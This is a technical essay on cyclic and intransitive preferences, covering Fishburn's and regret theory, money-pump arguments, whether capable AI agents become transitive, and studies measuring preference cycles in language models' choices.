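If a committee of utility functions decides by majority instead of unanimity, its preferences can be cyclic, like the adviser's majority choices among meeting places. In 1982, Peter Fishburn developed a theory in which an agent with cyclic preferences still has a best choice if it may randomize.

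Fishburn's theory assigns a number φ(X, Y) to each pair of options, instead of a utility to each option. The number is positive if the agent prefers X to Y, negative if it prefers Y to X, and 0 if it prefers neither. The function φ is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that φ(X, Y) = −φ(Y, X), and *bilinear*, meaning that its value for two lotteries is the average of its values for every pair of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Expected utility is the special case φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y), as *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out. In that case, φ(X, Y) + φ(Y, Z) = φ(X, Z), which guarantees transitivity. Fishburn's theory requires neither transitivity nor independence.

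Suppose φ is 1 for each step in the shop's cycle: a refund over a lamp, a lamp over credit, and credit over a refund. Consider a lottery that gives each remedy with probability 1/3. Against a refund, it scores 0 when it gives a refund, −1 when it gives a lamp and 1 when it gives credit, which averages to 0. It also averages 0 against a lamp and against credit, so no remedy or other lottery beats it.

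Such a lottery always exists when there are finitely many outcomes. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) derives this from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Imagine two players who each pick a remedy, with the second paying the first φ. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and by the theorem some random strategy earns at least 0 on average whatever the opponent does. That strategy is the unbeaten lottery. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes that Hugo Sonnenschein proved a more general result in 1971, for intransitive preferences that satisfy certain convexity and continuity conditions.

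The probabilities need not be equal. In Birnbaum's experiment, some participants always picked the gamble more likely to pay more. We can describe their preferences by letting φ be the chance that the first gamble pays more minus the chance that the second does. For the three gambles described earlier, φ is 1/3 for X over Y, 1/3 for Y over Z, and 1/9 for Z over X. The unbeaten lottery gives X with probability 3/7, Y with probability 1/7, and Z with probability 3/7. Each gamble's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two.

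This lottery settles what a cyclic agent should choose from a full menu, but only before the draw. After drawing a lamp, the shop's agent would still swap it for a refund if it could. The agent also has to accept the result of its own lottery, and Fishburn's pairwise numbers don't include that requirement on its behavior over time.

*Regret theory*, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and, separately, David Bell proposed in 1982, also allows cycles, and gives a psychological reason for them. An agent compares what it gets in each state of the world with what it would have got from the other option, and large disappointments count disproportionately. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be dry, wet or icy, and three couriers provide service of the following value:

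| Courier | Dry | Wet | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the agent squares the differences, courier A gets 1 + 1 = 2 points against B for dry and wet weather, and B gets 4 for ice, so the agent chooses B over A. By the same calculation, it chooses C over B and A over C. An agent that maximizes expected utility, with these values as utilities, is indifferent between all three because each averages 2.

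Both theories represent preferences by comparing pairs of outcomes, and regret theory is a special case of Fishburn's theory if the options' outcomes are statistically independent. The theories differ in the courier example, where the weather links the outcomes. The three couriers are identical as lotteries, because each provides a value of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. We can describe the agent's cycle only if we know what each courier does in each kind of weather.

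### When the probabilities are unknown

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem concerns preferences over *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. For example, one act might be "the lamp arrives on time if the roads are clear and a day late if they are icy". The theorem does not assume that the agent is given probabilities for the states. Savage's first postulate requires preferences over acts to be complete and transitive. Together, his postulates imply that the agent acts as if it had probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes, and maximized expected utility.

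An agent's choices between bets reveal the probabilities it assigns to events. If it would rather give a customer a voucher if there is ice than give the same voucher if there is a strike, it treats ice as more likely. Comparing bets on ice with bets on sequences of coin tosses narrows down the probability of ice. Transitivity matters for beliefs as well as values, because without it the agent could treat ice as more likely than a strike, a strike as more likely than a flood, and a flood as more likely than ice.

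Another of Savage's postulates, the *sure-thing principle*, plays much the same role as independence. If two acts have the same outcome when the roads are icy, the choice between them must depend only on what happens when the roads aren't icy. The agent that follows regret theory can also satisfy this principle, since a state in which two acts do equally well produces no regret. But its preferences can be intransitive, which Savage's postulates rule out.

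Savage's result matters for trained agents because nobody writes probabilities or utilities into a neural network. But it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state, so that a voucher is as valuable in a flood as on a dry day. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids this assumption by proposing to learn the utilities of whole acts directly from people's choices. These utilities need not separate into beliefs about states and values of outcomes.

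### From utilities to rewards

In a task with many steps, an outcome is a whole history of observations and actions. If a designer's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a reward at every step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards.

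In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences this is true of. The four axioms suffice if the reward may depend on everything that has happened since the task began, because we can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. A *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action, requires a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*.

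The axiom assigns each step t a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. Adding t at the start of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues state this entirely in terms of indifference between lotteries, so that the axiom doesn't presuppose utilities. They then prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r such that

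u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Suppose an apology has a reward of 1 and a discount of 1, a refund has utility 8, and credit has utility 5. An apology followed by a refund has utility 9, and an apology followed by credit has utility 6. The designer is therefore indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives either an apology followed by a refund, or credit alone, for an average utility of (9 + 5) / 2 = 7. The second gives either an apology followed by credit, or a refund alone, for an average utility of (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. With a discount of 0.5, the apology would reduce the difference in utility between a refund and credit from 3 to 1.5.

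Since a discount can't be negative, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. Suppose the shop wants to compare remedies, so it prefers that the second customer get credit if the first got a refund, and a refund if the first got credit. These preferences are complete and transitive over whole histories, but no Markov reward represents them. Bowling and colleagues note that an earlier counterexample with the same structure violates their fifth axiom, and that redefining the state can resolve it. Here, the shop could include the first customer's remedy in what the agent observes when the second customer arrives.

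Other goals can violate independence, one of the original axioms. For example, engineers sometimes ask for the best performance within a limit on average cost. Suppose the shop wants satisfied customers but will spend at most $20 per complaint on average. Remedy A costs $20 and produces 5 points of satisfaction, while remedy B costs $30 and produces 9. The shop prefers A, because B exceeds the budget. If half of all complaints turn out to need no remedy, and so add no cost or points, A averages $10 and 2.5 points, and B averages $15 and 4.5 points. Both are now within budget, so the shop prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show the violation.

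Their theorem applies to a designer's preferences as well as an agent's own, so a designer can use it to determine when a suitable reward exists. They also describe an efficient algorithm for constructing that reward.

### Acting as if and calculating

A representation theorem proves that a utility function exists, but it doesn't show that the agent contains one. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* likewise says that rational people need only act as if they maximize expected utility, because expected utility theory assesses the results of decision procedures and isn't itself such a procedure.

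The shop might use either of two agents. The first stores a utility of 10 for a lamp that arrives, 8 for a refund and 0 for a lamp that goes missing, and multiplies these by probabilities before each choice. The second follows a rule: send the lamp if its chance of arriving is above 0.8, refund if it is below 0.8, and toss a coin at exactly 0.8. They make the same choices between sending a lamp and refunding at every chance of arrival, so on Thornley's definition they have the same preferences between those options.

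The first agent is easier to update. If the shop decides that refunds are worth only 6, it can change one number in the first agent, and all the agent's choices involving refunds will adjust. In the second agent, it has to rewrite every rule about refunds. If the shop adds a new remedy, the first agent needs only a utility for it, while the second has no rule that covers it.

An agent could also *pursue* utility by looking for ways to increase it, for instance by finding a more reliable courier that nobody had offered. Neither of these two agents does that. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain choices among the lotteries on offer, and an agent can satisfy all of them without looking for others. A utility function over refunds and lamps, unlike the one in the triviality argument, predicts choices that an auditor hasn't yet observed, but it predicts them equally well whether the agent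 calculates or follows a rule.

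## Whether capable agents need transitive preferences

If agents became transitive as they became more capable, designers wouldn't have to train transitivity separately. The usual reason for expecting this is that cyclic preferences cost agents money. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates this with a professor who is offered a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank brings more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

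She starts with contract A. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin another round. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it could have had for less.

The money-pump argument doesn't establish that a capable agent will have no cyclic preferences. The pump works only if someone offers the swaps and the agent is willing to pay for them. The agent must also either fail to foresee the later offers or reason about them in a particular way.

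### Willingness to pay

An agent could have cyclic preferences and still refuse to pay for any swap. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by enough to still choose X at some small price. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dean can ask for a small chance of a payment instead. He also needs only one payment per round, because the professor can swap A for C and then C for B without paying, and pay only to swap B for A.

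A trained agent could fail to meet this assumption on a technicality. Suppose a language model chooses credit over a refund 96% of the time, but only 94% of the time when the credit carries a one-cent fee. If a preference means choosing an option at least 95% of the time, the model prefers credit to a refund but doesn't prefer credit minus a cent to a refund. Failing the assumption in this way offers the model little protection, because it would still pay the fee 94% of the time.

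Gustafsson adds that it isn't irrational to lose money one doesn't care about. The agent may therefore not be irrational, but the money it loses belongs to the shop.

### Meeting the trades

The shop's agent loses nothing by having cyclic preferences among refunds, lamps and credit as long as each complaint closes after one decision. These preferences become expensive if customers can exchange one remedy for another while the shop pays for the courier.

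Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how often agents meet money pumps, and he doesn't claim that they are likely to meet one. He says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects. But predicting that capable agents will lose their cyclic preferences requires some claim of that kind.

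In a preliminary draft, *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, Turocy (2005) doubts that the offers needed to exploit cyclic preferences would often come up by chance. An exploiter could arrange them, but would first have to discover the cycle, which Turocy considers difficult. This is much easier when the target is an AI model, because anyone with access to it can ask it about thousands of pairs of options in advance, and a cycle found in one copy is likely to exist in all of them. A widely sold agent that trades on its own is therefore more vulnerable to money pumps than a person is.

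### Agents that see the trades coming

Suppose the professor knows all of the dean's offers in advance, and that only the swap from B back to A costs $20. If she holds B, she will pay for that swap. Accepting B therefore means ending up with A minus $20. She prefers C to that, so once she has C she will keep it. Her initial choice is then between A and C. She takes C, refuses the next swap, and loses nothing. Reasoning from the last choice to the first like this is called *backward induction*.

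*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that works on her anyway. She starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping if she accepts one.

1. Pay $20 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

She knows that if she refused the other offers, she would accept C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would leave her with B, and she prefers A minus $20 to B. So she pays $20 for A, a contract she already has and could keep for free by refusing every offer.

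If she would always pay an extra cent to move one step up the cycle, the dean can price each offer a cent higher than the one after it. With a long enough list of offers, she pays over a million dollars at the start.

An older money pump by Rabinowicz also worked on agents who reason backward, but only if they trusted their own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. The newer pump avoids this requirement because choosing by backward induction always ends the negotiation. It assumes only that an agent that has chosen rationally so far will continue to do so, and expects to.

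Both pumps assume that an agent should choose based only on the options still open, not on the offers it has already refused. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this assumption is very restrictive. An agent that decides at the start to refuse every offer, and sticks to its plan, keeps A without paying anything. Gustafsson argues that such resolve is irrational, but designers could still train agents to have it.

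### Ahmed's self-regulating agent

*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends another way for an agent with cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, which Gustafsson discusses under the name *self-regulation*. The agent works out which results it would accept if it could choose directly among the results of all its available plans. It then avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to a result it would not accept.

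If the agent's preferences form a cycle, every contract loses to some other one, so the agent needs an unusual rule for choosing from the full list. Gustafsson's rule discards an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything that the first option beats. This discards A minus $20, because A beats it and also beats B, the only contract that A minus $20 beats. A, B and C remain acceptable. A self-regulating professor therefore refuses to pay and then takes B.

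Gustafsson objects that the agent with cyclic preferences knows refusing will leave her with B, which she likes less than A minus $20, so she is acting irrationally by her own preferences. Ahmed answers that even if she is, nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and he is right. But a designer mainly wants to know whether the agent will lose money, and Ahmed's answer is a good one for that purpose.

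Gustafsson also constructs a money pump that works on self-regulating agents. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that will give her each of the three contracts with probability 1/3, and that she would pay $40 to move one step up her cycle. The dean offers to go away for $20. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer her, for $40, the contract she prefers to the one she drew.

She knows that she will accept that offer whatever she draws, so refusing to pay now gives her each contract with probability 1/3, minus $40. Paying now gives her the same chances, minus $20. She would reject both gambles if she could simply choose the free ticket, so self-regulation gives her no reason to choose one over the other, and she pays the $20. She could avoid paying only if she were able to turn down the later swap despite preferring it.

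### Missing links

Even if money-pump arguments succeed, they show only that cyclic preferences are costly. Behavioral Transitivity also rules out missing links, as when an agent always chooses A over B and B over C but tosses a coin between A and C.

A shortsighted agent of this kind also loses money, though more slowly. If it holds A and the dean offers C, it accepts half the time. When it accepts, it then pays for B and pays again for A. When it refuses, the dean can repeat the offer. But an agent of this kind that looks ahead is better protected than the professor. The pump that starts with an offer to keep A for $20 works only if the agent is certain to swap A for C at the end, and this agent might not. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument that rational preferences have no gaps, and designers who want gaps have to answer that argument too.

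### Whether advanced AI would remove its own cycles

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improving AI systems would notice that circular preferences waste their resources and would modify themselves to remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, points out that an agent can waste resources this way even if no one exploits it. For example, people whose preferences among cities run in a circle will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. Yudkowsky's argument leaves open what an agent should value. Any of the six possible rankings of three pizza toppings will keep a diner from paying for a series of swaps that leads back to the original topping.

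The best version of the case that capable agents need transitive preferences relies on ordinary training and doesn't need an agent that examines and rewrites itself. If an agent loses reward whenever it pays to return to where it started, reinforcement learning makes those payments less likely. An agent trained on long tasks with a budget, such as booking and rebooking couriers, will have many chances to make such payments, and the more capable agents will be those that learned not to. Grace argues against Shah that agents face pressure toward consistency, and this would be pressure of that kind.

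In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues against the stronger claim, often made by AI safety writers, that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy (one worse than some other available strategy) unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes transitivity and doesn't imply that an agent loses anything by violating it. Money-pump arguments are meant to show such a loss, but they need the further premises discussed above.

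One could defend the phrase "coherence theorems" as a loose name for many results that each link a kind of self-defeating behavior to a kind of inconsistency. The two sides may not disagree much about cyclic preferences, since nobody denies that the professor loses $60. The disagreement matters more for conditions such as completeness, where it is much less clear that a violation leaves an agent worse off.

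A better reply is that an agent can avoid the losses and still have cyclic preferences. Suppose the professor never buys back a contract she has given up. With three contracts, she then makes at most two of the dean's swaps, and with n contracts at most n − 1. But her choices still form a cycle if each pair of contracts is offered to her on a separate occasion. Likewise, an auditor who offers the shop's agent one pair per session would still find its cycle, even if the agent had learned never to exchange a remedy twice for the same customer. The philosopher Adam Bales similarly argued in 2023 that an AI system could avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximized expected utility.

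Looking for cycles also takes computation. A hundred options contain 161,700 triples, and checking them all may cost more money than the agent would lose to the cycles. An agent that loses a few cents a year has little reason to search, and training will rarely penalize a cycle that the agent seldom encounters. The pressure that Omohundro and Yudkowsky describe is real, but it is a pressure to avoid losses, and an agent can do that without ranking its options.

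### Cycles that cost nothing

Turocy asks whether a preference cycle could ever be useful. In his model, an agent repeatedly chooses between two goods, drawn at random with fixed probabilities that it knows. It cares only about how often it gets each good in the long run.

Suppose the shop wants to use refunds, lamps and credit equally often, to balance its cash and its stock. Each pair of these remedies comes up a third of the time. An agent with a fixed ranking gives its top remedy two thirds of the time, its middle remedy one third, and its bottom remedy never. An agent with cyclic preferences gives each remedy a third of the time, as the shop wants.

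Turocy proves that no agent needs a cycle to do this. With three goods, an agent can achieve any feasible pattern by drawing a ranking at random for each choice, and it never needs more than three rankings. He presents this as a defense of transitivity, since a cycle can expose an agent to exploitation without getting it anything it couldn't get otherwise. But within the model a cycle doesn't harm the agent, so selecting agents for the right long-run pattern wouldn't remove it. Turocy also notes that some of these random mixtures produce majority cycles, as the adviser's choices among meeting places did. An agent that can't randomize, perhaps because it runs at temperature 0, can get equal shares in this example only by choosing in a cycle.

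### Cycles that help an animal survive

In some models, cyclic preferences are an advantage. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes one that the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer published in 2007. An animal that has to survive the winter chooses between foraging options that are equally nutritious but differ in their chance of success and their risk of predation. The best option depends on the animal's energy reserves. For a range of intermediate reserves, the strategy that maximizes fitness includes intransitive choices.

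An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal must find food at least once in two days and can stay safely at home once it has eaten. It has access to the same two of the three patches below on both days.

| Patch | Finds food | Finds nothing but survives | Is killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

If the animal is still hungry on the second day, it should go to whichever of its two patches is more likely to have food. Its chances of survival therefore depend on its choice on the first day as follows:

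- With A and B available, starting at A gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70, and starting at B gives 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.71. It should choose B.
- With B and C available, starting at B gives 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.752, and starting at C gives 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.60 = 0.756. It should choose C.
- With A and C available, starting at A gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76, and starting at C gives 0.756. It should choose A.

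So the animal that is most likely to survive chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Patch A is a better place to start when the animal can fall back on C the next day than when it can only fall back on B. If all three patches were available on the second day, whichever pair the animal faced on the first day, the cycle would disappear, and the animal would rank A first, C second and B third.

An auditor who records only the patch chosen on the first day will see a cycle, even though the animal is doing as well as it can. Training it to be transitive over patches would make it more likely to die. The same could happen to an artificial agent if the options it turns down today remain available tomorrow. One could remove the cycle by treating "A with C in reserve" and "A with B in reserve" as different options, and this seems like a good place for a designer to make an exception.

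### The self-torturer and the spectrum of pains

Some philosophers think that even ideally rational people can have cyclic preferences. If they are right, we can't infer that an agent's preferences will be transitive just because it reasons well.

In a 1990 thought experiment by Warren Quinn, the *self-torturer* wears a device that gives him constant pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he prefers each setting to the one before. At 1,000 he would be in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to get back to 0. Quinn thought that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

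The main reply is that neighboring settings do differ, even if nobody can feel the difference directly. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with three, but not between two lumps and three. That person can tell one lump from two by comparing each cup with the three-lump cup. If the pain at setting 1,000 outweighs the $10 million the self-torturer has received, some of the thousand steps must have added more than $10,000 worth of pain, and he was wrong to want those steps. But this calculation assumes that each setting's pain has its own value and that the increases add up, and someone who rejects transitivity may reject those assumptions too.

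Larry Temkin uses a longer series to argue that "better than" itself isn't transitive. The series starts with three days of severe torture. Each step after that is a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, and it seems worse than the step before. After enough steps, the series reaches a hangnail that lasts for an extremely long time, which seems better than the torture. Temkin thinks that which factors matter, and how much, can depend on which two outcomes are being compared.

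Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also rejects transitivity but doubts this argument. The series depends on fairly precise trade-offs between the intensity and duration of pain, and it isn't clear what those trade-offs are. Baumann also points out that if the criteria change between comparisons, critics can say it is no surprise that the comparisons don't produce a consistent ranking.

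### Baumann's three lunches

Baumann's own example needs only three options and keeps the criteria fixed. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. He hardly notices a price difference of $2, but a difference of $4 matters to him. Baumann assigns numbers to the differences between meals, not to the meals themselves, and adds them up:

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
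|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Each total is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. The differences in taste add up, since 0.3 and 0.3 make 0.6, but the differences in price don't. Baumann concludes that cyclic preferences can be rational when they depend on at least two criteria and a difference on one of them doesn't count in proportion to its size. When only one criterion matters, he thinks cycles are irrational.

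Baumann rejects the proposal that Fred should make his preferences transitive by valuing each meal separately and then comparing the results. He argues that options have no absolute utility, and that we can judge how desirable something is only by comparing it with something else. He also says that Fred would stop trading once he saw that he was being money-pumped. And if Fred's preferences are acceptable on other grounds, a money pump could show at most that some irrationality is blameless and unavoidable.

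Baumann is probably right that Fred isn't confused, but Fred still has to choose a lunch. Baumann accepts that Fred has no best option and that this can make choices hard. That may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but it is inconvenient in an agent that constantly has to choose between options.

The example also suggests how trained agents might come to have cyclic preferences. A language model can compare two remedies on price and on speed, rather than scoring each remedy separately. If it ignores small differences and lets large ones decide, its choices can form a cycle without any mistake that its training would penalize.

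### What to expect without special training

A designer can reasonably expect a capable agent to stop cycling through the same options when the cycle occurs within a single task and reduces its reward. For example, an agent trained to manage a delivery budget probably won't pay to switch couriers three times and end up with the one it started with. If the agent trades with people who can study copies of it beforehand, the designer should also test it against more elaborate money pumps, because an agent that reasons backward can still lose money to one.

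There is much less reason to expect the same agent's choices on separate occasions to fit a single ranking. The shop's agent answers one customer at a time, and no customer sees all three choices that make up a cycle. Training might reward the agent for satisfying each customer without giving it any sign that its choices conflict. The pressure against choosing at random where Behavioral Transitivity requires a reliable choice is even weaker, because an agent with a little foresight can avoid most of the harm. A designer who needs Behavioral Transitivity to hold will have to test for it, and probably train for it too.

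## How transitive language models' choices are

Several research groups have looked for cycles in the choices of language models not trained to be transitive. Cycles are rare when the options are investments or simple gambles, much rarer than if the models chose at random. They are more common when the options are moral wrongs. Even models with few cycles usually violate stricter conditions on how often they choose one option over another.

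### Investments and gambles

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by return and risk, and also tested triples of portfolios. For each of the seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), they used 1,080 prompts to show every pair from 180 triples in both orders. They averaged the log odds over the two orders and treated the option with the higher odds as preferred, however small the difference. They counted a triple only if the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The *transitivity index* is the share of these chains in which the model also favored A over C.

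A model that tossed coins would score 0.5, because the third comparison would go either way equally often. The twelve models scored between 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 1.000, for Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The second-lowest score was 0.957, for Qwen 3 8B. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the minimum, but its table of results includes Haiku's lower score.)

Sampling noise can't explain the cycles in the open-weight models, because Buchanan and Foster read those models' choice probabilities directly from the network. For the Claude and GPT models, they had to estimate the probabilities from 25 answers to each prompt, or 50 for each pair of options. An option that a model chooses with probability 55% will get fewer than 25 of 50 answers about a fifth of the time. Some of Haiku's cycles may therefore be due to noise in pairs where the model was nearly indifferent,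 although the same procedure found no cycles in Sonnet or the two GPT models.

These scores probably overstate the models' transitivity somewhat, because in a third of the comparisons one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and the open-weight models never got these wrong. The scores also depend on how the question is worded. When Buchanan and Foster tried two new wordings, the scores of Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 3 8B fell from about 0.99 to 0.89 on one of them.

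Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles. Three of the sets came from Tversky. Each language model chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, ten in each order, in each of six formats for the prizes and chances, for a total of 60,000 choices. For each combination of language model, set and format, the researchers separately compared weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture-of-rankings model with an alternative that allows any choice rates. They counted a violation when the data favored the alternative by more than about 3 to 1. They found violations in only 11 of 600 tests, ten of which were tests of the mixture model.

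All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The base models, which Meta had trained only to predict text, had none. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the answers more variable. Another possible explanation is that the base models' choices depended little on the gambles. If a model always picks the first gamble listed, its choices look like coin tosses when both orders are pooled, and coin tosses fit the mixture model. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has preferences among gambles.

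### Moral trade-offs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty. The researchers built six sets of seven situations, from the most severe violations to the least, and presented all 21 pairs in each set in both orders. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers turned reasoning off so that they could read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer. This produced 60 sets of 21 probabilities.

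A single ranking fit all 21 majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. If a model had settled each pair by a coin toss, a ranking would have fit only about one set in 400, so these choices are far from random. The other 24 sets contain real cycles, since there was no sampling noise. Each may contain only a few, because seven situations form 35 triples and one cyclic triple is enough for a set to fail.

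Wasson and colleagues also checked whether the model followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. Only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. This test resembles Behavioral Transitivity with a threshold of 0.9 but is stricter, because a set fails if it has even a few pairs where neither option reaches 0.9. Such a set may still satisfy Behavioral Transitivity. The researchers published all the probabilities, so anyone could check how many of the other 52 sets satisfy Behavioral Transitivity.

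The rankings were also unstable. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of those from the individual sets. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that these models share a stable moral hierarchy.

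Averaging didn't make Llama 4's choices transitive. Wasson and colleagues list 11 cyclic triples among the 35 in its averaged choices, more than the eight or nine expected from coin tosses.

### How few cycles can go with significant violations

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* seems to contradict the results on portfolios. It reports that seven open-weight models violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling noise can explain. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

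For each triple in which the strong condition requires some minimum rate for the third choice, the researchers recorded how far the actual rate fell short. They then estimated how large the average shortfall would be if each item had a single score and the model only added the same kind of random noise to every score. To do this, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of choosing one item over another from the difference between their overall win rates. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, all of which obey the strong condition apart from sampling error. This method is approximate because an item's overall win rate is a good stand-in for its score only when the scores aren't too spread out.

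The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in all 27 combinations of model and task for which the researchers list results. This remained true for each wording and each presentation order separately, so averaging over prompts can't be the whole explanation.

A model can violate the strong condition without any cycles, for example by choosing X over Y and Y over Z 90% of the time each, but X over Z only 88% of the time. Fifty items form 19,600 triples, and a test with that much data will detect even small shortfalls in the X-over-Z rate if they occur in many triples. In the tests with a fixed wording and order, the average shortfall exceeded the noise level by 0.02 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

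A model can also violate the strong condition without violating Behavioral Transitivity. For example, a model that chooses X over Y 99% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and X over Z 95% of the time violates the strong condition but satisfies Behavioral Transitivity at every threshold of 1/2 or higher. The strong condition tests whether all the options lie on a single scale. That is more than a designer needs if the aim is only that a model which reliably chooses X over Y and Y over Z also reliably chooses X over Z.

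Some of the violations are nevertheless real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favors sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

| Source | Options | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | A chain of two majority choices extends to the third | 86% to 100% of chains, depending on the model (coin tossing: 50%) |
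| Song and colleagues | Gambles, in sets of 5 | Weak stochastic transitivity, or a mixture of rankings | 11 violations in 600 tests |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral wrongs, in sets of 7 | One ranking fits all 21 majority choices | 36 of 60 sets (coin tossing: 0.24%) |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral wrongs, in sets of 7 | The model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 sets |
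| *Multiple latent orderings* | Jokes, people, cities and isotopes, 50 of each | Strong stochastic transitivity, allowing for noise | Violations in all 27 combinations listed |

A single scale can still be a good approximation. Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple utility function, with one parameter for risk aversion and one for overall scale, to the log odds of their seven open-weight models. It accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation on pairs selected to make the parameters easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. So even for portfolios, where cycles are rare, this utility function leaves out much of what determines how strongly a model favors an option.

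### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that a model violates the strong condition because it has several rankings, each transitive, and different rankings determine different answers. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators, so a model could plausibly absorb several points of view without merging them.

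The researchers express this idea as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(X, Y) = Σ w(k) × [a(k)/2 + (1 − a(k)) × B(k; X, Y)]

Here w(k) is the probability that ranking k governs the choice, and B(k; X, Y) is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing X over Y based on ranking k's scores. With probability a(k), the model ignores the scores and picks X or Y with equal chance. They allowed up to five rankings and estimated the weights from the data. To summarize the weights, they calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

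On whom to sacrifice, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The last figure is doubtful because it is close to the maximum of five. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. People's choices in the same dilemmas also split into several rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first of these.

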